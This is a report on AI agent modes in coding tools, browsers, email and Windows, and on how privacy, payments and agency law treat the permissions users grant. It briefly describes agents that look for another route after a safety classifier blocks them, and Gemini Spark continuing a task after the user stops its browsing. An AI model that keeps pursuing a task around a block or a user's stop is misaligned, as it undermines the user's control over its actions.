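# Granular consent and AI agent modes: what users authorize when they turn one on

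## What does a user switch on when they enable an agent mode?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. For example, it can send an email rather than just draft one, as a chatbot would. Companies now build agents into programming tools, web browsers, email services and operating systems. Most of these products have some form of agent mode, a user setting that lets an AI system act as an agent or act with fewer checks than before. The setting is usually a switch or one line in a drop-down menu.

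### From proposal to action

The language model inside an agent only produces text, so it cannot act on a computer by itself. An ordinary program around it, called a harness, gives it a list of tools (read a file, run a command, open a web page) and scans the model's output for requests to use one. These requests are called tool calls.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and upload the result. After some reading and editing, the model produces a tool call that names the terminal as the tool and `git push` as the command, which uploads changes to a shared code repository. Before running the command, the harness compares the call with the agent's permissions, the rules about which data the agent may reach and which actions it may take, with or without asking. If the rules require the user's agreement, the harness holds the call and displays an approval prompt, which asks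 the user to allow or refuse this one action. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* explains that in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the company's code editor, the prompt shows the exact command, and a user who objects can press Skip and write a correction. If the user approves, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model as text. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle repeats.

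A long task can take many of these cycles. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post for a mode of its coding agent, acknowledges that asking every time prevents the user from starting a large task and walking away. One remedy is to give a broader answer to the prompt, and the other is to turn on a mode. In VS Code, a broader answer can approve every command that begins with the same words, either for one session or permanently.

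### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's Manual mode puts an approval prompt in front of most file edits, terminal commands and network connections. Auto mode hands that review to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic documents the order of the checks, and the `git push` from before would go through them like this:

1. The harness looks for a rule the user has already written that allows the command, forbids it or demands a prompt. With a few exceptions, such a rule settles the matter.
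2. If there is none, the harness checks whether the action only reads, or only edits files in the working directory. Most actions of that kind run at once. A push does neither.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default it lets an ordinary push through, even to the repository's main branch, and blocks a force push, which can overwrite the shared history.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. The user gets a notification, not a question. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the approval prompts come back.

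So a user who would have refused that push to the main branch no longer gets the chance, unless they anticipated it. They can type "don't push" into the conversation, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

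Besides changing permissions, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though the agent still asks where the user's instructions explicitly depend on it. The agent uses an approval prompt to get permission for an action it has already selected, and a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. Suppose the user could have meant either of two configuration files. If the agent edits the wrong one, only a clarifying question would have caught the mistake. A safety classifier would have no grounds to block the edit, since it isn't dangerous, and in auto mode an ordinary edit inside the working directory wouldn't reach the classifier anyway.

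The nudge is a behavior setting: it changes how an agent conducts itself within its permissions, such as how often it asks questions or how long it keeps trying. Auto mode is therefore a preset, a named option that sets several permissions or behavior settings together. It is easy to miss the second half of this one. The launch post describes only the change of reviewer. Anthropic's documentation does disclose the nudge, in one sentence, under a heading about eliminating permission prompts. Somebody who went by the heading would expect fewer prompts and would get fewer questions as well. (Some users never make the choice at all, since new terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless something overrides it.)

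### Bypass Approvals and Autopilot in VS Code

VS Code once listed the same two changes separately in a menu. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary behind the Copilot assistant, described three levels for an agent session in its changelog for the editor's March 2026 releases. They were Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Bypass Approvals removes the confirmation dialogs, but the agent still stops when it has a question that only the user can decide. Autopilot also approves every tool call, and it resolves those questions without the user until the agent judges the task complete.

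Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tested this by telling the agent to research a piece of Microsoft software and, if it found more than one repository, to stop and ask which to link. Under Bypass Approvals, the agent searched without any dialogs, found several repositories, and stopped. This fits Microsoft's description, but one prompt in one preview version is little evidence of how reliably the agent stops. Bypass Approvals already approves all tool calls, so a user who switches to Autopilot allows no new ones but is no longer asked to make decisions, such as which repository to link.

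The documentation is less clear about which modes make the agent retry automatically after errors. GitHub's changelog lists retries as a feature of Autopilot, and Microsoft's current reference page, *Manage approvals and permissions*, mentions them only for Autopilot. Microsoft's tutorial attributes them to Bypass Approvals as well. The product may have changed between these accounts, or one of them may be wrong. Either way, a user can't tell from the name "Bypass Approvals" whether the agent will give up after a failed command or try again.

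The names of the permission levels have since changed, too. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142*, the release notes for October 2026, announced a gradual switch to a newer harness for new sessions, with levels called Manual permissions, Assisted permissions and Allow all. Allow all looks like the successor to Bypass Approvals, and Autopilot has moved to a separate menu of agent modes. Under Assisted permissions, a language model reviews each request, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. When the feature became generally available in October, GitHub (2026) said that requests the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead and all others go to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent first, so the two products differ on when a user hears about a doubtful action, even though both use a model to review actions.

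### Browsers, inboxes and operating systems

Programmers tend to know what a command does, but consumer agents ask for authorization, or permission to act on a user's behalf, from people who may never have used a terminal.

Google's Gemini assistant can operate websites in Chrome through a feature called auto browse. The master switch in Chrome's settings is labeled "Let Gemini browse for you". Once it is on, the user describes a task, reviews a plan and clicks Start Task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* notes at the review step that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them. Clicking Start Task therefore also accepts disclosures to recipients that Gemini will select. Google says the agent still "aims to" ask before it sends messages, submits web forms or opens sites with highly sensitive financial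 or health data, and it may hand control back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It needs separate permission to sign in with saved passwords. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

Gemini Spark, Google's assistant for email and other ongoing work, reaches further. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, it can draw on connected apps, past chats, location and websites where the user has signed in. In Gmail it can search the mailbox, draft and forward messages, reply to threads and apply labels. It asks for confirmation before certain actions, sending messages among them. Three of its features bear on how much control the user keeps:

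- It runs tasks on a schedule, and Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.
- It can use a browser on a remote computer, and that browser keeps sign-in cookies for future sessions.
- If the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, the browsing ends but the task may not. Gemini tries to work out how to continue, possibly with the remote browser or a different tool. Cancelling the whole task takes a different Stop button.

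Google does not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview setting, off by default, that creates separate accounts for agents and lets apps such as Copilot request access to six folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the device. In the builds current in December 2025, Windows asked for permission before an agent first opened those folders, and the user could set each agent's access to always, ask or never. That choice covered all six folders together, so a user could not share Downloads but withhold Pictures.

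Labels can also overstate what a mode does. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which the agent "doesn't pause to ask". But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website, and others that it prohibits outright, such as making purchases. These limits probably benefit the user, but the label doesn't reflect them.

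### What one switch can change

Across these products, enabling a mode can change seven things, though no single product changes all seven at once. Two of them, what data the provider keeps and what it does with that data afterwards, are data uses rather than permissions or behavior settings.

| What can change | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent reaches | Permission | Apps on Windows can request six personal folders |
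| Actions it may take unasked | Permission | Allow all in VS Code runs every tool call |
| Who reviews an action | Permission | A classifier takes the user's place in Claude Code's auto mode |
| Questions it asks | Behavior setting | Autopilot answers questions that would otherwise wait for the user |
| Persistence | Behavior setting | Autopilot retries after errors; Spark may look for another route after the user stops its browsing |
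| Memory | Data use | Spark's remote browser keeps sign-in cookies for later sessions |
| Training | Data use | A provider may train later models on what the agent read and did |

The table's categories are approximate. Saved cookies are a data use, but they also affect access, because the next session can begin with the user already logged in to their accounts. Training fits the categories least well. Providers of consumer chatbots usually govern it with an account-wide setting, which an agent mode may leave unchanged. Even then, the setting can come to cover the pages and files an agent opens, as well as typed messages.

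### The rule from privacy law

Privacy law has long dealt with single clicks that cover many things. The best-known statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. An inbox is full of such data, much of it about people other than its owner. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how personal data is processed. Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that investigates complaints, can order a controller to change its practices, and can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or four percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

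A person's consent is one of the legal grounds on which a controller can process their personal data, and it must be specific, informed and not bundled with other choices. Auto mode pairs fewer prompts with fewer questions, which looks like bundling in the everyday sense. It is much less clear whether this is bundling in the legal sense, because a user who turns on a mode is authorizing an agent to act, which is not automatically consent to the processing of personal data. For example, a coding agent that stops asking which file to edit may not process any personal data.

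How far does the rule that consent must be specific, informed and unbundled apply to agent modes? Where the law doesn't require such consent, would the rule still work as a design standard for companies?

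## When is consent specific, informed and unbundled in privacy law?

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) spreads its rule on consent across several provisions. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign that a person agrees to the processing of their personal data. Article 7 adds that the controller must be able to prove the consent, keep the request apart from other matters and let people withdraw. Recitals 32, 42 and 43 fill in details. Recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding on their own.

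The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) mostly reissue advice from 2018, with new text on only two points. Courts can depart from the guidelines, but the guidelines show how the authorities that impose the fines interpret the law.

These tests apply only where a controller relies on consent. A screen that fails them doesn't make the processing unlawful if the controller has properly relied from the start on one of the other five legal grounds, known as lawful bases.

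### What each test demands of a screen

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without detriment. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't run unless the user turns on location tracking and accepts advertising based on their data. Photo editing needs neither, so the consent is invalid. In another example, a lifestyle app requests motion-sensor data it doesn't need, then works only to a limited extent once the user withdraws consent. The EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. But a fashion retailer may go back to sending general discounts when a customer withdraws consent to personalized ones, since the customer loses only an extra benefit.

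Unequal power can also prevent consent from being freely given. The EDPB thinks employees can rarely refuse their employer without fear of consequences, so an employer that turned on an agent for its staff could rarely treat their clicks as consent.

For consent to be specific, the controller has to decide what the data is for before it asks, and state that purpose narrowly. Phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. The EDPB wants to prevent function creep, the gradual widening of purposes after people have agreed. Its example is a cable TV network that has consent to use viewing habits to suggest films. If the network later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising, it has to ask again.

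Informed consent has a minimum content. Before answering, the person should be able to learn:

- who the controller is
- the purpose of each operation
- what kinds of data the controller will collect and use
- that they can withdraw
- where relevant, that the controller will use the data for automated decisions, or that a transfer abroad carries risks

A notice can put some of this information behind a further click, but if the first layer omits the controller's identity or the purpose, the controller will struggle to prove that the person knew it. The wording has to make sense to an average person, and the EDPB describes a company that tests its text on customer panels until they understand it. The request must also name any other controllers that want to rely on the same consent. That would be awkward for an agent that picks recipients during a task, as Gemini does when it browses in Chrome.

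The list does not directly cover how software will behave while it works, such as whether it will ask or guess when an instruction is unclear. But the EDPB adds that some situations call for more information than the minimum.

Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act that clearly means yes. Ticking a box counts, as does swiping a bar or turning a phone in a figure eight, provided the screen explains what the gesture means. Silence, pre-ticked boxes, scrolling and simply continuing to use a service don't count.

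Processing special category data, such as data on health or religion, generally requires explicit consent, given in an express statement, unless another exception applies. Ticking a Yes box beside "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" meets this requirement, but ticking one beside "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" does not, because the person has only acknowledged a fact. An agent with access to a mailbox is likely to come across health data eventually, so the wording of its consent request could matter.

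The controller also has to prove that the person consented. The EDPB suggests keeping information about the session in which the person agreed, a description of the steps they followed, and a copy of what they saw. Showing that the website was configured correctly isn't enough, and the controller shouldn't collect more data than the proof requires. If a product's menus change as often as VS Code's permission levels have, the record would have to include the labels and explanations shown when the user agreed.

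Finally, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB's example is a music festival that collects consent to marketing with one click, at any hour, but makes people phone on business days to withdraw it. This breaks Article 7(3), even though the call is free. Someone who agreed in an app must be able to withdraw in the same app, without paying for it or getting a worse service. Processing from before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the controller must then stop, and must delete the data unless another lawful basis justifies keeping it. It can't quietly switch to another basis because the person withdrew consent.

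### One choice for each purpose

Granularity means how finely a consent request is divided into separate choices. The GDPR divides requests by the purpose of the processing. Recital 32 lets one consent cover all processing for the same purpose. Recital 43 presumes that consent is not free if people cannot consent separately to "different personal data processing operations" where separate consent would be appropriate. Read alone, Recital 43 could mean a separate choice for every technical step, but the EDPB reads the two recitals together. Each purpose therefore needs its own consent, which can cover several operations.

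The EDPB illustrates this with a retailer. In a single request, the retailer asks customers to let it send them marketing emails and share their details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because a customer who wants the shop's emails can't get them without agreeing to the sharing. A valid version would need two questions, for instance:

- May we use your email address to send you our offers? Yes / No
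- May we share your contact details with the companies named here, so that they can send you theirs? Yes / No

Both questions may concern the same email address, so splitting consent by data item would not have separated them. The EDPB accepts one consent for all partners that the retailer has named and that will use the details for the same purpose, so the second question does not need a separate box for each company.

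Suppose an email agent reads a thread, checks a calendar, looks up a colleague's address and saves a draft, all to arrange one meeting. These are four operations on several kinds of data, but they plausibly serve one purpose. If the provider relies on consent, one yes could cover all four, but training a future model on the same thread would be another purpose and would need its own yes, even though the provider already holds the data.

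Software usually divides choices by data source or action rather than by purpose. Phone permissions cover sources such as contacts, camera or location, and approval prompts cover actions. A company could therefore ask about every folder and every command and still bundle two purposes. It could also satisfy the granularity rule by asking once about one purpose, even if the agent then takes a hundred actions, so consent law may not break an agent mode into small decisions.

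A lot then depends on how broadly a company may define a purpose. A footnote in the EDPB's guidelines quotes an older opinion that lists "marketing purposes" among the phrases that are usually too vague, yet the guidelines' retailer example treats marketing as one purpose shared by all the partners. The retailer probably supplies the missing detail by naming the companies and saying what they will get. By that standard, arranging a particular meeting at the user's request looks specific enough, but "carrying out your tasks" looks much closer to a vague phrase like "improving users' experience". The guidelines predate today's agents and don't settle the point.

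### Three meanings of "unbundled"

People use "bundling" for three different faults in a consent request, and a screen can have one without the others.

Under Article 7(2) of the GDPR, a written request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from other matters, and the EDPB adds that a person can't consent to data processing by the same action that accepts a contract. A request placed inside the terms of service and accepted with the same "I agree" button therefore fails, even if it describes a single harmless purpose.

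A request can also combine purposes, as the retailer's did. That request would have been invalid even if it had been optional and had appeared on its own page, separate from any contract.

A company can also require consent to data use that its service doesn't need. Article 7(4) is aimed at this practice, and the photo-editing app is an example. If the app had separate boxes for location and advertising but wouldn't open until the user ticked both, the user would have no more choice than before.

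The ban on conditions isn't absolute. Recital 43 only presumes that consent isn't freely given when it is a condition of service, although the EDPB expects exceptions to be very rare. A company can overcome the problem by offering a genuinely equivalent version of its own service without the extra data use, but a competitor's version doesn't count. If the service needs the data, Article 7(4) doesn't apply, and the EDPB says consent is then usually the wrong lawful basis because the company can rely on the contract instead. Courts and regulators have since had to decide which data uses are necessary for particular products.

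All three meanings concern requests to process personal data, so the two changes in Claude Code's auto mode are bundled in any of these senses only if they involve separate purposes for someone's data.

### California and China divide choices differently

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines consent in almost the same words as the GDPR and ties it to "a narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Neither does agreement obtained through dark patterns, which are interface designs that substantially impair a person's ability to choose. But California mostly lets businesses process data until people opt out, so businesses need consent less often than in Europe. They need it, for example, to sell the data of a consumer under 16.

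The state's regulations cover choice architecture, the way a screen presents its options, in more detail than the GDPR's text does. The options must be symmetrical, so that protecting one's privacy takes no more effort than giving it up. A banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" fails. The regulations also address bundled choices, with the example of an app that shows gas prices near the user. The app needs the user's location for that, but it may not use the same request to get consent to sell the location to data brokers, because the user would have to accept an incompatible use to get the expected one.

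California's example therefore depends on what the user would expect. That test is easier to apply to agents than a count of purposes. The regulations cover personal information, so they wouldn't apply merely because auto mode asks fewer clarifying questions, but it still makes sense to ask whether a user would expect fewer questions.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires "separate consent" for particular kinds of processing. A company that relies on consent needs a separate one:

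- to pass personal information to another organization that will handle it for its own purposes
- to make personal information public
- to use images from cameras in public places for anything other than public security
- to process sensitive personal information
- to send personal information abroad

The statute doesn't define the term. A later regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, describes it as a person's specific and explicit consent to a particular act of processing. The law also forbids companies to refuse a service because someone withholds consent, unless the service needs the data.

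China's list can require separate consents where the GDPR would require only one. If an agent used a patient's records to book a specialist abroad, EU law might treat that as one purpose, although the health data would probably need explicit consent. In China, a company relying on consent would need one consent to use the sensitive data and another to send it abroad. The Chinese rule requires extra consent where the legislature sees extra risk, so it is closer than the GDPR to how an approval prompt works.

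### The Digital Omnibus

More granular consent usually means more requests. The EDPB acknowledged in 2020 that people who see too many consent requests stop reading them, a problem called consent fatigue. Recital 32 says an electronic request should not be "unnecessarily disruptive", though the EDPB accepts some interruption where a smoother design would leave it unclear whether the person consented. The EDPB expects controllers to find remedies for consent fatigue and cites a common proposal, consent through browser settings, which would still have to separate the purposes and name the controllers.

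The European Commission tried to build on this idea in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. Users would have set their tracking preference once, in the browser, and websites would have had to respect it. The Commission also wanted to move the cookie rules into the GDPR from the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on storing or reading information on people's devices.

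The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected both changes when it agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council would exempt more purposes from cookie consent, such as a website's own anonymous visitor statistics. It would also let people refuse with one click and bar a site from asking again about the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had suggested six months, and Germany thought three were enough, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In California, a business must wait twelve months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale of their data to allow it again.

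More important for agents, the Council's text would add to the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and operating AI systems. On this legal basis, a company doesn't need people's consent, but it must weigh its interests against theirs, and they can object. Companies already use this basis for training, though lawyers dispute how broadly it applies. If the provision became law, fewer AI companies would have reason to ask for consent.

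None of these data and cookie provisions is law yet, although the part of the Omnibus that delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026. Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can start only when the Parliament has its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In October, Rudl expected that to happen in February 2027, but the date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item published on 7 December 2026 by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks have paused after a split inside its largest group, the European People's Party. The members also have more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions to consider, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb.

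If the Council's version passed, member states would have another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law. None of the changes KIberblick describes rewrites Article 4(11) or Article 7, so the tests for valid consent would stay much the same, but companies would have to meet them in fewer cases.

### A checklist for consent screens

Where a controller relies on consent under the GDPR, the answer to each of these questions should be yes:

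1. **Purpose:** Does the request state a purpose narrow enough to rule out other uses of the data?
2. **Separate purposes:** Can the person accept one purpose and refuse another?
3. **Separate from terms:** Does the request stand apart from the contract and the terms of service?
4. **No unnecessary condition:** Can the person still use the service if they refuse a data use that it doesn't need?
5. **Information:** Can the person learn beforehand who the controller is, what data it will use and how to withdraw?
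6. **Clear act:** Does the person do something that can only mean yes and, where special category data requires it, make an express statement?
7. **Proof:** Could the controller later show what this person saw and did?
8. **Withdrawal:** Can the person withdraw as easily as they agreed, without a penalty?

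## Which parts of enabling an agent mode does consent law govern?

When a user clicks Start Task in Chrome, they authorize Gemini to operate websites for them. The click may also be a second legal act, consent to what Google does with their personal data during the task. Whether it is consent depends on Google's lawful basis for using that data, which the button doesn't show.

Authorization helps determine whether the agent's actions count as the user's own, for instance whether a hotel can hold the user to a booking, while consent helps determine whether a company may process someone's data. A user can give one without the other. A coding agent may process no personal data, and someone who consents to training on their old chats authorizes no action.

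Nearly every authorization of a consumer agent involves processing personal data, since an agent can't answer an email without reading it. But the user doesn't have to consent to all of that processing, because European law has a separate lawful basis for data that a company needs to do what its customer asked.

### What the contract covers

Under Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may process personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person. The EDPB's *Contractual necessity for online services* (2026), a short summary of guidelines from 2019, gives the example of an online shop that uses a customer's home address for delivery. The shop needs no consent for this. But if the customer chooses a pick-up point instead, the address is no longer necessary, and the shop must find another lawful basis for using it or stop.

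By the same reasoning, an agent that moves a meeting needs the user's calendar and the other person's email address, but not the user's bank statements, even if a connected app makes them available.

A provider can't make data processing necessary just by mentioning it in the contract. Under the consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), processing isn't necessary if it is merely useful or if there is a realistic, less intrusive alternative. If an agent could find the right email with a search, the contract probably wouldn't justify copying the whole mailbox to the provider's servers.

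Whether processing is necessary therefore depends on what the service is. A company could advertise an assistant that knows everything about its user, then argue that it needs all of the user's data to deliver one. Privacy World's *When is it necessary to process personal data to perform a contract* (2019) explains that the guidelines limit this argument in two ways. The company should consider whether an ordinary user would expect the processing, and it must separately assess any parts of the service that could work independently. If a preset combined an email agent, long-term memory and personalized advertising, the company would have to show that the processing was necessary for each one.

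A provider almost certainly couldn't rely on its contract with the user to process data for advertising. Memory is harder to judge. The EDPB says a hotel search engine can't rely on the contract to build a profile of a customer's spending habits, but a provider has a better argument if someone chose its assistant because it remembers their preferences.

For some other uses, a provider may be able to rely on legitimate interests, and the EDPB mentions fraud prevention as a possible example. It also says that improving a service usually requires either legitimate interests or consent, and training future models seems to be a form of service improvement. A provider could therefore run tasks under the contract, monitor for abuse under legitimate interests, and ask for consent only for a few extras. The tests for valid consent would then apply only to those extras, although the GDPR's other duties,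 such as fairness and data minimization, would apply to all of the processing.

The EDPB also warns that people and companies may both mistake accepting terms of service for consenting to data processing. It expects companies to explain which legal basis covers which processing.

Agents make this harder because a company must choose its lawful basis before processing starts, while the agent chooses many of its steps later. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen and two co-authors conclude that consent and purpose limitation, the rule that ties data to purposes stated in advance, become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand. This seems too strong for an ordinary errand. The GDPR requires a purpose, not a list of steps, and "move my meeting with Anna to Thursday" states a purpose whichever steps the agent takes. The argument is more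 convincing for a standing instruction such as "keep my inbox under control", where the agent has to work out its goal.

### Where European law calls for consent

In four situations that agents are likely to meet, a provider can't simply choose the contract or legitimate interests.

One part is access to the user's device. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent for storing or reading information on a device, even if the information isn't personal data. An exception covers what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested. Opening a file at the user's request probably falls within this exception, but sending usage statistics to the provider probably doesn't. A coding agent that handles no personal data could therefore still need consent to send those statistics.

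Contractual necessity isn't among the exceptions to the ban on processing special category data, as the EDPB points out in its guidelines. An email agent could therefore lawfully handle dinner plans under the contract and still need explicit consent to process a message about the user's diagnosis. The user can't give that consent for the other people who appear in the mailbox.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law firm Bristows lists three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract with them, and authorization by law. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to reject unsuitable tenants without asking. The landlord's click authorizes the agent, but the consent exception would require consent from the applicants, who haven't given it. The United Kingdom recently narrowed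 its version of this restriction to decisions that use special category data, although people can still challenge other automated decisions and ask for human review.

The Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service, such as Google Search or Chrome, with data from its other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented as the GDPR defines consent. The gatekeeper cannot rely on contract or legitimate interests instead, and the few remaining grounds, such as a legal obligation, will rarely fit an assistant. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once within a year.

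An assistant that draws on someone's searches, browsing and mailbox could easily fall under this rule. It is less clear whether briefly consulting two services for one task counts as combining their data.

### "Explicit consent" in payments law

The EU has already had to separate these legal acts for payments. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, lets people give other companies access to their bank accounts. For example, a budgeting app can read their transactions, and a payment service can start a transfer for them.

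PSD2 uses the word "consent" in more than one sense. Under Article 64, a payment counts as authorized only if the payer has consented to it. This report calls that kind of consent an authorization. Article 94(2) requires payment companies to get the user's "explicit consent" before processing the personal data they need. The GDPR uses the same phrase for health data, but it may not mean the same thing in both laws.

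In its 2020 guidelines on PSD2 and the GDPR, the EDPB treats the explicit consent in Article 94(2) of PSD2 as a contractual requirement that is additional to the GDPR's rules and distinct from GDPR consent. The lawful basis for running the payment service is normally the contract. Before the user enters into it, the company must make them fully aware of which categories of data it will process and for what payment purpose. The user must also explicitly accept the clauses covering this, which must be set apart from the rest of the contract.

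People must be able to refuse GDPR consent without detriment, but a budgeting app can't offer that choice for account data because it can't produce a budget without it. Under contractual consent, the data is a condition of the service, and asking for consent is meant to ensure that the customer notices that condition. In 2023 the Commission proposed a successor law that uses the term "permission" for the user's agreement to payments and account access, which would reduce the confusion between the two kinds of consent.

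An agent mode's "Allow" button can be separate, specific and explicit without being GDPR consent, so a provider that displays one isn't necessarily bound by the consent rules on refusal and withdrawal. Lawmakers can also require a clear, separate yes that isn't GDPR consent, as they did for payment data. No general EU law does this for agent modes, so a provider that separates its authorization requests in this way is mostly making a design choice.

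The difference also matters when a user changes their mind. Withdrawing GDPR consent usually obliges the company to delete the data. Switching off an agent mode stops the agent from acting again, but it doesn't recall the emails the agent sent or cancel the orders it placed.

### How far does an authorization reach?

Agency law, which governs when one person can act for another, is the closest guide to what an authorization covers. U.S. courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of case law. Under the Restatement, a representative has actual authority to act when they reasonably believe, based on what the person they represent has communicated, that the person wants them to act that way. This authority covers the acts mentioned and those "necessary or incidental" to the person's objectives.

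Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon. The assistant may enter the traveler's name, pay the fare and accept the airline's conditions, even though the traveler didn't mention these steps. Opening a credit card in the traveler's name to get a discount would go well beyond the request.

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument can't hold authority of its own. US statutes partly address contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute enacted by every state except New York, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act adds that the electronic agent's action must be legally attributable to the person who would be bound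 by the contract.

A user can therefore owe money for an order they never saw, which fits Google's warning that users are responsible for Gemini's unexpected purchases. The statutes help less when an agent buys something its user plainly didn't want, because the dispute is then about whether the purchase is attributable to the user.

Authority depends on what a representative could reasonably understand the instructions to cover when they acted, while consent depends on whether the company stated a specific purpose before asking. If the instructions leave something out, the representative can still do whatever the errand reasonably requires, but a gap in a consent request counts against the company that wrote it. A person can also validly grant very broad authority, as in a general power of attorney, but can't validly consent to every possible use of their data.

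The authority test suits actions better, since nobody can list every step of an errand in advance. It also applies to behavior that consent law mostly doesn't cover, such as guessing instead of asking. If a human assistant can't tell which of two files a client means, and could easily ask, it is hard to call a guess reasonable. A user who turns on a mode that discourages questions has arguably told the agent to guess. That argument is much weaker if the user learned only that there would be fewer approval prompts, which is all they could learn from the launch post for Claude Code's auto mode.

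Agency law assumes a representative who shares the client's common sense, owes them duties and can be sued for breaking them. An AI agent can't be sued, and it may judge oddly which steps are incidental to a task. This is a reason to infer less authority from a short instruction to an AI agent than from the same words to a person.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The user's authorization doesn't bind the websites that an agent visits. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tests the legal consequences. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

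In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' approval but without Amazon's. Her decision relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court compared an online account to a safe deposit box, which you can't get into with a friend's key unless the bank also lets you in.

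The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. It did so because it concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, not because the customers' approval was enough. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

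So the court didn't have to decide whether a user's authorization can replace a website's. It limited its ruling to "access" under the two hacking laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Someone who only turned on a shopping assistant would probably not expect such a claim.

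The result might also differ for an agent that runs on its provider's computers. Ropes & Gray notes that the decision leaves open what happens when a provider's system contacts a website directly. Gemini Spark's remote browser appears to work that way. The legal position could therefore change when Spark moves a task from the user's own browser to the remote one, even though the user's instruction stays the same.

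Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and now relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

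Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, saying in a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson said that apps which shop for customers should respect a store's decision not to take part. Perplexity sees Amazon's campaign as an attack on users' freedom to choose their software. Whichever view prevails, a provider can't promise its users that a website will accept their agent.

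### What the consent rule binds

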